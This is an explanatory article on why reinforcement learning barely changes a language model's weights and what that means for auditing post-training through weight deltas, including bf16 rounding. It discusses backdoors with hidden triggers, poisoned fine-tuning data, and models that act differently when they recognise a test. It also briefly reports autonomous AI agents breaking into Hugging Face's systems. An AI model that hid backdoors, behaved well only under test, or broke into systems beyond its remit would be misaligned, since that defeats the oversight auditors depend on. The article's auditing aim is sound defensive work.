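# What the small size of reinforcement learning weight changes means for auditing post-training

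## Weights, post-training and what an auditor checks

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Developers set the weights by training the model in several stages. The last stage is now often reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can change a model's behaviour a great deal while changing its weights very little. That is a problem, or possibly an advantage, for auditors who want to use the weights to find out what a developer trained into a model or whether somebody has altered it since.

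The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025, having trained it from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to write hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of working before it answered, often going back over its own steps. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of the two models and found 86.0% effectively unchanged. They report that the training took over 8,000 steps, while DeepSeek reports a total of 10,400.

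Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as "effectively unchanged" if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001, so some of the 86% may have moved slightly. Both sets of weights were in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The other 14% is still a large number of weights, amounting to tens of billions in a model with hundreds of billions.

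### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that illustrates the usual training sequence, with published data for every stage. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable at each point in the text. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet at holding a conversation or following instructions.

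Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The 7-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples, many written by other language models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. For Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The model being trained does not generate any answers during this stage.

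In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, and an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with the known solution, scores them. Researchers call such training on-policy because the text comes from the model being trained. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts and had another language model score open-ended chat, where no such check exists. The use of the term "reinforcement learning" varies, and Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to DPO as well, although DPO involves no sampling.

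Not all developers follow this order. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, skipped SFT and DPO. To measure what one stage changed, an auditor needs to compare its result with the predecessor checkpoint, the saved model from which that stage started. This is the base model for R1-Zero and the DPO model for the RLVR stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model. Comparing Olmo 3's RLVR model with its base model would combine the changes from SFT, DPO and RLVR.

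### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe as the dominant one for reasoning models. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, 512 answers in total, which the model wrote with some randomness in its choice of words. A fixed rule scored every answer for correctness and for putting the working and the result between the required tags. Then came the comparison that gives the method its name. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward $r_i$ set against the rest of its group:

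$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0), ignoring the format score, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong gives no signal, and Ettinger and colleagues drop the groups of answers to such questions.

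Two mechanisms limited how far a training step could move the model. DeepSeek generated answers for 16 steps at a time, so the later steps trained on answers from a slightly older version of the model. Once the new version's probability for an answer had moved far enough from the old version's in the rewarded direction, moving it further no longer improved the training objective. The second mechanism was a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point.

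All this yields a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction in which to move it and how strongly the objective responds. How far the weight actually moves is up to the optimizer. Most developers of language models use Adam or a close variant, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient ($\hat m$) and one of its square ($\hat v$), and changes the weight by

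$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number the developer chooses, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say the gradient of one weight is 0.002 at step after step. Then $\hat m$ is 0.002, the square root of $\hat v$ is also 0.002, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by $\eta$. A second weight with a steady gradient of 2 moves by $\eta$ as well. Under plain gradient descent, where the step is $\eta$ times the gradient, it would have moved a thousand times as far as the first.

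So the learning rate sets the size of the step and the gradient mostly supplies the direction. But if a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ averages out to nearly zero and the weight hardly moves. If gradients suddenly grow after being small, $\hat v$ lags and the step can exceed $\eta$. Miahi and Belilovsky prove an upper bound on the step, which is 1.41 times the learning rate at the settings they list for DeepSeek's models.

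DeepSeek's learning rate was 0.000003. The median weight in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a size of about 0.01, so one step at that rate would shift it by three parts in ten thousand. But 10,400 such steps in the same direction would add up to 0.03, three times the weight's original size. Because a low learning rate limits only the size of each step, it doesn't explain the 86% on its own.

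### Measuring a change in the weights

Write the weights before a training stage as $\theta_0$ and those after it as $\theta_1$, each a list of $n$ numbers. The weight delta is the difference between them:

$$\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$$

To call a delta small can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. One can count. Update sparsity is the share of entries in the delta that are zero, or near enough to zero, and the 86% is a figure of this kind. Or one can measure distance. Relative displacement is the length of the delta divided by the length of the starting weights,

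$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert}$$

where the length, or norm, of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The two need not agree. Take a model whose weights are all about the same size. Change every weight by 0.1% and the relative displacement is 0.001, with no weight left as it was. Double one weight in a million, leave the rest alone, and the relative displacement is again 0.001, but now 99.9999% of the weights are identical.

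Neither figure shows what happened to the model's output. For that the usual measure is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which tells how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the trained model gives the next token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the original gives it $q(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

and one averages this over many positions in a text. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. With only two possible tokens, a shift from 50–50 to 51–49 gives 0.0002, and a shift from 50–50 to 90–10 gives 0.37.

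Fisher information connects the change in the weights to the change in the output. It describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in its weights, and it takes the form of a matrix $F$ with a row and a column for every weight. For small deltas, as Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, sets out,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

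Doubling a delta quadruples its effect, and the delta's direction also changes the effect, possibly by a lot. For example, a model might have two weights, where the entry of $F$ is 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the entries that record how the two act in combination are zero. Moving the first weight by 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 0.005, while moving the second by the same amount gives 0.00005. The two deltas are equally long and equally sparse, yet one has a hundred times the effect of the other. A real model's $F$ would have billions of rows, too many to write out, but Shiromani computes the product for a given delta directly.

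### Why look at weights at all

Auditors usually examine a model by questioning it, but a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present, so a tester who never tries the trigger will see a normal model. If the trigger is a run of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ candidates. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that models are also becoming "eval-aware", or able to tell a test from ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was.

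Looking inside the model while it runs only partly solves this problem. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) observes that methods based on activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a particular input, often need inputs similar to the training data. Developers of open models often don't release that data, and a backdoor trigger is by definition unlike the inputs an auditor would otherwise try. The weights are the same whatever the input, and if training put a backdoor into the model, the change that created it is somewhere in the delta. But a delta is a list of billions of unlabelled numbers. A small delta might be easier to examine because there is less of it, or it might be harder if a malicious edit can be as small as the change from an honest training stage.

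An auditor may examine the weights to answer three questions. One is what behaviour a given stage of training added. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Poisoned fine-tuning data is one of several possible causes, and anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can look for it.

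An auditor may also check whether anyone has altered the model since its developer signed it off. This requires establishing only that the model is the same one, not how it works. If the developer recorded a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the current file, since any change to the file will give a different hash. The check takes more work if no hash was recorded, or if the weights have changed for a legitimate reason such as conversion to another number format.

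The remaining question is whether the developer trained the model as it declared. A company might state that it used certain data and a certain method and did nothing else. If that is true, the weights must be ones that this training could produce.

### What the auditor holds

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what material they can compare. The existing schemes for classifying access are a bit coarse for this purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, counts model weights as "white-box" access and puts training data, documentation and logs in a separate class, "outside-the-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun include weights, checkpoints and training data under white-box access, but acknowledge that in practice an investigator may have the weights without the data. For evidence from weights, it helps to distinguish four situations.

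An auditor who has only the final weights can't calculate how post-training changed them, because there are no base weights to subtract. The auditor can still run the model, inspect it, and check its hash against a reference hash, if one exists. This is the case for Qwen 3 32B, because Alibaba has not released its base model.

An auditor who has only the base and final weights can compute a single delta, which combines the changes from all stages of post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, lists only these two versions for Google's Gemma 3 4B. For OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss model, the study had a checkpoint for each stage, which allows a separate delta for each. The auditor also has to know the order of the stages, since reinforcement learning came after DPO in OLMo 2 but before it in Apertus.

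An auditor with the complete training record can repeat a stage and check whether it produces the same weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which describes new training runs on the published materials for OLMo 2, gives an idea of what that requires: the starting weights, Adam's running averages at that point, 576 data files in the exact order that the original random seed produced, and the settings for each later stage. Even so, the starting checkpoint did not restore the state of the random-number generator, though dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) was set to zero, which removed one obvious source of randomness.

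Developers of closed models may hold all of this, but outsiders mostly do not. Goyal and colleagues describe the argument over access as unresolved in November 2026, with companies citing trade secrets and privacy. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Public research on weight deltas therefore relies on open models, and more thorough comparisons rely on the few open models whose developers release more than the final weights.

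## How much reinforcement learning changes the weights

In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues made the first count by comparing released models from before and after a training stage, weight by weight. Their ten pairs of models covered seven training algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are preference methods. The share of weights that stayed unchanged ranged from 68.5% to 96.0% across the ten pairs, compared with 6–15% across three SFT stages.

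The same paper reports exceptions to both ranges. An appendix lists another ORPO model with 53% of its weights unchanged. When the team applied SFT to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using correct answers the model had written itself, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Two DPO models trained on text unlike their own output kept only about 7% of their weights unchanged. The training method alone is therefore a poor guide to how many weights change, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how closely the training text resembles what the model would have written.

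In the DPO model and the PRIME model examined layer by layer, the changes were spread about evenly across layers and across the weight matrices inside each layer. The normalization layers, small sets of weights that rescale the values passing through the network, hardly changed. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found much the same in models with 7 billion weights. They also found that reinforcement learning rarely changes the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, or the last, which turns numbers back into token probabilities. An auditor therefore can't save much work by looking at only part of the network.

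Mukherjee and colleagues also computed the rank of the deltas. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers, and its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by adding up multiples of the others. Some memory-saving training methods, such as LoRA, force the delta of each matrix to have a very low rank, for instance 8, by representing its millions of entries as the product of two thin matrices. In the four models the paper reports, the deltas from full training had an average rank of 99.2–99.8% of the maximum, which is too high to represent this way.

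A delta that changes only a fraction of a matrix's entries can still have nearly full rank. Suppose training changes 20% of the entries in a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row then has about 800 changes, and even random numbers scattered this densely would give the delta nearly full rank. Rank counts every direction in the delta equally, however small. Measures of "effective rank" weigh directions by size, so they can be far lower.

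### The count depends on the test

Mukherjee and colleagues used a default tolerance of 0.00001 from the software library PyTorch to allow for the limited precision of bf16. But the tolerance is the same for every weight, while the gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight.

Between each power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight near 0.001 lies between 1/1024 and 1/512, so the distance to its neighbour is

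$$\frac{1/1024}{128} \approx 0.0000076$$

If training moves this weight up to the next value, the number stored in the file grows by about 0.8%, but the weight counts as unchanged because the difference is below 0.00001. Near 0.0001, the gap between values is only about 0.0000005, so a weight can move by 20 values, nearly a tenth of its size, and still count as unchanged. Above 1/512, the gap is at least 0.000015, so the test detects every change.

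For files in bf16, this error can only make the measured share of unchanged weights too high, because identical values always pass as equal and some different values do too.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They call a weight $w$ unchanged if its new value $\hat w$ satisfies

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

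Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 1/256 (0.39%) of the larger one. Values within 0.1% of each other must therefore be identical, so checking whether weights match to within 0.1% is equivalent to comparing the files bit by bit.

In November 2025 they reported counts for twelve RLVR models and three SFT models. RLVR had left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. Under the stricter test, RLVR still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, but it no longer left most weights unchanged in every model.

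The choice of test affects the count much more for some models than for others. The first five rows below come from the appendix where Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their counts with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which misses changes only in weights smaller than about 0.000002. The last two rows are for models in which Wu and colleagues counted changed weights with the old tolerance and Zhu and colleagues counted them with the new test.

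| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B, GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The Eurus model was at the top of the original range. On the strict test, its share of changed weights rises from 4% to 28%. The DeepSeekMath figure barely moves, so almost none of its changes were small enough to fall below the tolerance.

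Even with a single test, the ranges for SFT and reinforcement learning can overlap. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found 60% of weights unchanged in one SFT model and 47% in one reinforcement learning model. An auditor who knew only these percentages could easily mistake one kind of model for the other.

The share of unchanged weights also depends on which checkpoint one subtracts. Shiromani compared released models bit by bit and found that the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B left 76% of the weights unchanged, which agrees with the strict figure above. For Zephyr 7B, another DPO model, he found 26%, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues give 7.7%. Ignoring changes below a tolerance can only raise the share, so these two figures can't come from the same pair of files. The lower figure may also cover Zephyr's SFT stage.

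### How far the weights move

Shiromani computed the relative displacement in October 2026 for a range of open models, mainly Olmo 3 7B. The table shows it next to the bit-by-bit count for the same deltas.

| Training stage | Relative displacement | Weights unchanged in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, two long windows (Olmo 3 7B) | 0.37–0.38 | 0% |
| SFT (Olmo 3 7B) | 0.15–0.16 | 1% |
| RLVR directly from the base model (Olmo 3 7B) | 0.0006–0.0015 | 53–72% |
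| RLVR after DPO (Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B) | 0.0007–0.0011 | 61–79% |
| RLVR after DPO (OLMo 2 1B) | 0.0005 | 60% |
| DPO (Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, Zephyr 7B) | 0.0004–0.0014 | 26–79% |
| DPO (OLMo 2 1B) | 0.0009 | 48% |

SFT and reinforcement learning differ much more on this measure than on the count. Olmo 3's SFT stages moved the weights about a hundred times as far as its largest RLVR displacement. Pretraining moves them further still. Shiromani also measured shorter stretches near the end of the first and longest pretraining stage. The shortest, at 814 steps, had a displacement of 0.027, about 18 times the largest RLVR displacement in the table.

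The SFT figure is specific to Olmo 3, however. The SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B moved the weights by 0.026, and that of OLMo 2 7B moved them by 0.039. When DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, the weights moved by 0.12. All of these changes are still much larger than those from the RLVR stages, but to tell whether a change is unusual, an auditor would have to compare it with the change from similar training of a similar model.

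In some of these models, the share of weights that changed is a poor guide to how far the weights moved overall. The DPO stages of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 1B moved the weights by almost the same distance, 0.00084 and 0.00085, but 76% of the weights stayed the same in Tülu and 48% in OLMo. Fewer changes can add up to the same distance if each is larger, and the smallest change that bf16 can record is larger for larger weights.

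A short calculation gives an idea of which weights moved in the Tülu model. Every recorded change is at least 1/256 of the weight it happened to. If the 24% of weights that changed were of typical size, those changes would produce a displacement of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.24}}{256} \approx 0.0019$$

The measured displacement is less than half of this, so the changed weights must be smaller than average.

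About two thirds of the weights that changed in Tülu 3 8B's RLVR stage moved by a single bf16 step, to the neighbouring value. When Shiromani set these changes to zero, the share of unchanged weights rose from 79% to 93%. The displacement fell by half, from 0.00071 to 0.00036, so these small changes are not negligible when measuring distance.

The number format affects the count of changed weights far more than the displacement. Shiromani trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with GRPO while keeping its weights in 32 bits. After 150 steps at the lowest of three learning rates, the displacement was 0.0003, but essentially every weight had changed. He also repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from its published recipe, again in 32 bits. When he rounded the results to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the starting ones, against 47.9% in the released model, and the displacement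 was within 1% of the original run's. Rounding therefore erased the changes to many of the weights that appear unchanged in a released model. Mukherjee and Peng, who worked on the first count, now include numerical precision and the choice of optimizer among the proposed explanations for the unchanged weights, in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026).

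### What happens as training gets longer

Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from a single PRIME run. The share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 80%. The same weights kept changing. On average, about 7% differed between one checkpoint and the next, which would have been enough to reach every weight well before the end of training if each interval had changed different ones. Another 8% of the weights changed at some point but ended up back at their starting values. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained for more than 20 times as many steps as the PRIME model and still had 86% of its weights unchanged, so the team conjectured that training length matters mostly early on.

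They described the remaining 72% of weights in the PRIME model as untouched by training, but that is true only of the stored values. Miahi and Belilovsky compared models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights after every optimizer step, rather than only at the start and end of a training stage. About 99% of the bf16 values were the same from one step to the next, and over 98% were the same across eight steps. Yet about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so training produced updates for nearly all of them, but most were too small to change the stored values.

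Later evidence fits poorly with a floor of 80% unchanged weights. Nvidia's ProRL project tested much longer reinforcement learning than usual, training a 1.5-billion-weight model for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues found 38.4% of the weights unchanged in the first ProRL model and 36.3% in the second. In three other RLVR models that started from the same weights, 45.5% to 53.8% were unchanged. This comparison does not isolate the effect of training length, because the other three models were trained on narrower data, either mathematics or code, and the second ProRL model used a different algorithm.

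Comparisons within a single run avoid that problem. Zhu and colleagues tracked one block of the network in a run of their own at steps 240, 720 and 1,200 and found more changed weights each time. Wu and colleagues followed two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, through PPO training, and the share of unchanged weights fell gradually in both. Accuracy went up and down, so it did not improve steadily as more weights changed.

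The distance from the starting weights can keep growing when the number of changed weights can't grow much further. DeepScaleR and the first ProRL model started from the same weights. The share of weights that changed is fairly similar, at 46% in DeepScaleR and 62% in ProRL, but ProRL moved four times as far (0.0032 against 0.0008). An auditor judging whether a developer trained for longer than it declared would probably find distance more useful than the share of changed weights, provided the learning rate is known.

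Displacement grows more slowly than the number of steps. In Shiromani's GRPO run at the lowest learning rate, it went from 0.00013 at the first measurement, after 25 steps, to 0.00034 after 150, so six times the steps produced 2.6 times the displacement. Steps of equal size would have increased it sixfold if they had all moved each weight in the same direction, and about 2.4 times (the square root of six) if their directions had been random. Much of the movement evidently cancels out, which helps explain how DeepSeek could take more than 10,000 steps without moving most weights very far.

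### How many weights "few" amounts to

DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so the 14% that changed come to about 94 billion, too many for an auditor to inspect one by one. That is more than thirteen times the total number of weights in Olmo 3 7B. Storing just the new values in bf16 would take 188 gigabytes, and recording which weights they belong to would take more.

R1-Zero's true share of changed weights is probably higher, because the 86% figure relies on the fixed tolerance. The appendix with the stricter counts omits R1-Zero. For the twelve models it covers, the stricter test raised the changed share by 0.4 to 30 percentage points, which is too wide a range to usefully correct the R1-Zero figure. "Small subnetwork" is not an accurate description for the ProRL models, which changed more than 60% of their weights. However, the first of them moved by only about 0.3% of the weights'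 norm.

R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is also the largest model in any of these comparisons. The next largest is Tülu 3 70B, which Mukherjee and colleagues measured for SFT and DPO but not for RLVR. After that comes a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, in which Zhu and colleagues found 91.7% of the weights unchanged after RLVR. Shiromani's released models have between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues' models have between 1 and 7 billion. None of these studies includes a frontier model trained in 2026, and the developers of closed models don't publish the checkpoints that an outsider would need to measure one.

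Extrapolating to fill the gap would be risky, because model size and training length seem to have opposite effects. On the strict test, DPO left 88% of the weights unchanged in the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3 model, compared with 76% in the 8-billion-weight version. Mukherjee and colleagues found more generally that larger models change less than smaller ones in the same family, but longer runs change more. A frontier run is likely to be both larger and longer than most of the runs behind these figures. Serving the model in an 8-bit format would complicate the comparison further, because a coarser format hides more of the small changes.

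## How low-precision numbers hide small changes

Developers release most open models in bf16, which can represent only certain values. If training changes a weight by less than about half the distance to the next available value, the saved file still contains the old value. An auditor who subtracts the files from before and after training then gets zero for that weight, even though training changed it.

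### The format, bit by bit

A bf16 number uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. Its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1+\frac{f}{128}\right)$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $E$ is the exponent field read as a whole number, and $f$ is the fraction field, from 0 to 127. The exponent picks out two neighbouring powers of two, and the fraction picks one of 128 evenly spaced positions between them. The value 0.02 is not among the available ones. The nearest is 0.0200195, which looks like this:

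| Field | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | positive |
| Exponent | 01111001 | 121, which gives $2^{-6}$, or 1/64 |
| Fraction | 0100100 | 36, which gives 1 + 36/128 = 1.28125 |

Raising the fraction from 36 to 37 gives the next value up, 0.0201416, which is 0.000122 away. The gap doubles at every power of two, so for a weight of 0.2, whose exponent is three higher, it is eight times as wide, at 0.00098.

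The 32-bit format fp32 has the same eight exponent bits as bf16 but 23 fraction bits instead of seven, so its values lie 65,536 times closer together. A bf16 number is in effect an fp32 number without its last 16 bits. It covers the same range in half the memory, but with less precision. An older 16-bit format, fp16, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, so it is more precise than bf16 but covers a smaller range.

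### The rounding threshold

Software that stores a result in bf16 normally rounds it to the nearest available value. An update therefore has to carry a weight past the halfway point to its neighbour before the stored number changes. If the weight's size lies between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the spacing is $2^{e-7}$ and the halfway point is $2^{e-8}$ away. As a fraction of the weight, that is

$$\frac{2^{e-8}}{|w|}, \quad\text{which falls from } \frac{1}{256} \text{ at } |w|=2^e \text{ to } \frac{1}{512} \text{ as } |w| \text{ approaches } 2^{e+1}$$

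An update smaller than 1/512 of the weight is always lost to rounding, and one larger than 1/256 always changes the stored value. For updates between those sizes, the result depends on where the weight lies between the nearest powers of two below and above it.

For the weight of 0.02, the halfway point is 0.000061 away. At DeepSeek's learning rate, a typical Adam step is at most about 0.000003, or a twentieth of that, so a single step leaves the stored value as it was. If the software keeps the exact running total somewhere else, 21 steps in the same direction will change the stored value. If it doesn't, the weight will never move. The same calculation for other sizes, again with steady steps of 0.000003, gives:

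| Size of weight | Distance to halfway point | Steps needed if the total is kept | If the total is not kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000019 | 1 | moves at every step |
| 0.002 | 0.0000076 | 3 | never moves |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 21 | never moves |
| 0.2 | 0.00049 | 163 | never moves |

The same update is far more likely to change the stored value of a small weight than that of a large one. This fits the earlier calculation for Tülu 3 8B, in which the weights that changed had to be smaller than average. An auditor therefore can't take a cluster of changes among small weights as a sign that training targeted them, because equal updates to every weight would produce the same pattern.

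### What a single training step changes

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of bf16 values stay the same at each step, although nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient. This held for five models from three families (Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion). They trained each model with GRPO on competition mathematics for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. Even in the steps with the most changes, more than 98% of the values stayed the same.

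The sizes of the weights explain most of the result. At this learning rate, the dividing line is about 0.00077 (256 times 0.000003), and between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger than that. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the rest of the gap to weights whose gradients keep changing sign, so that Adam takes less than a full step, and to weights that are far from a halfway point.

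If rounding is responsible, nearly all the stored values should stay the same at the start of each run, and more should change as the learning rate rises from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged values did begin near 100% and fell to its lowest point, about 98%, at around step 20. It then rose to between 99% and 99.5%, although the learning rate stayed constant. The paper attributes this later rise to Adam's running averages settling down.

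A figure of 99% unchanged per step is a poor guide to how many weights will differ at the end of training. Suppose a weight of 0.02 rises by 0.000003 at each step and the software keeps the exact total. After its first change, the stored low-precision value changes about once every 41 steps. A comparison of two consecutive steps would therefore show no change about 98% of the time, although the exact value changes at every step. If many weights behave this way, each step changes the stored values of only a few of them, but different ones each time.

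Per-step figures matter to engineers who must copy a model from the machines that train it to the machines that generate its answers. In a live system, Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed values of a 7-billion-weight model. The patches averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model, and the receiving machines rebuilt the bf16 weights exactly. Such patches could also serve as a record of training.

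### Where the small updates go

Training software stores weights between steps in one of three ways. The method determines whether an update too small to change a low-precision weight can still have an effect later, and each method leaves different evidence.

| Arrangement | What happens to a small update | What an auditor sees in a bf16 release |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 master weights, bf16 computation | It adds to a running total and may register later | Zeros wherever the total stayed below the threshold |
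| bf16 weights, no master copy | The software discards it | Zeros for nearly every weight above a certain size |
| fp32 throughout | It takes effect immediately | The same kind of zeros as with master weights; almost none if the developer releases fp32 files |

The standard setup, called mixed precision, uses master weights. The optimizer updates these weights in fp32, and the software rounds a copy to bf16 for each computation step. The rounded copy is used to generate answers and compute gradients, but small updates still accumulate in the fp32 weights.

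It isn't entirely clear which setup produced the 99% figure. The main text of Miahi and Belilovsky describes fp32 master weights, but an appendix calls the five-model runs pure bf16. In one test that did use master weights, on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same from step to step, so the per-step figure evidently doesn't depend on the master copy. The master copy does affect the final delta, because without it a weight can't build up a change over many steps.

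### Training without a master copy

Dropping the master copy saves memory, and it is easy to do by accident. Shiromani describes how this commonly happens: a user loads the model in bf16 and passes it to a training program with mixed precision switched on, and the program then updates the bf16 weights directly. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way with SFT and DPO (not reinforcement learning) for 600 steps and compared the results with runs that kept fp32 master weights.

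| Learning rate | Weights that never changed, no master copy | Size above which a typical step can't move any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.00026 |
| 0.000005 | 90–91% | 0.0026 |
| 0.00005 | 36–46% | 0.026 |

The right-hand column is 512 times the learning rate. The median weight magnitude in this model is about 0.011, so the cutoff is far below the median at the two lower learning rates and above it at the highest. With master weights, essentially every weight in the same experiments had changed by the end, as measured in fp32.

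The missing updates also change the delta's length and effectiveness. At the two lower rates, the runs with master weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far as the runs without them. Shiromani measures effectiveness by leverage, which is how many times more a delta changes the model's outputs, in KL divergence, than a random change of the same length. Comparing deltas of equal length, he found that leverage was 1.8 to 7.3 times lower without master weights. For SFT at a relative displacement of 0.002, for instance, leverage was about 32 with master weights and just under 7 without them.

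Another of his measures could mislead an auditor more directly. It tests whether the largest changes fall on the weights to which the model's outputs are most sensitive, with 1 meaning no particular tendency. At the lowest learning rate, it was between 5 and 14 in runs without a master copy and between 0.4 and 1.4 in runs with one. An auditor who saw only the runs without a master copy might conclude that training had targeted the most sensitive weights. The pattern actually came from rounding, which blocked changes to all but the smallest weights.

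When updates are applied directly to bf16 weights, lowering the learning rate makes each update smaller and also causes more of them to be lost to rounding. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that this changes how developers should choose the rate. They trained only the last few blocks of a network and looked for the best learning rate as they included more blocks. When they quadrupled the number of blocks, the best rate fell to a quarter of its value with fp32 master weights, but only to half with direct bf16 updates. This pattern held for SFT, for DPO and for RLVR on a model with 8 billion weights.

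Stochastic rounding is a known remedy that needs no master copy. It rounds at random to one of the two nearest values the format can store, with the closer one more likely. For the weight of 0.02, an update of 0.000003 would have a 2.5% chance of moving the stored value by a full 0.000122, so the average change would equal the intended update. In a model trained this way, an auditor would find changes among weights of every size, some of them partly due to chance.

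### How common it is, and what it costs

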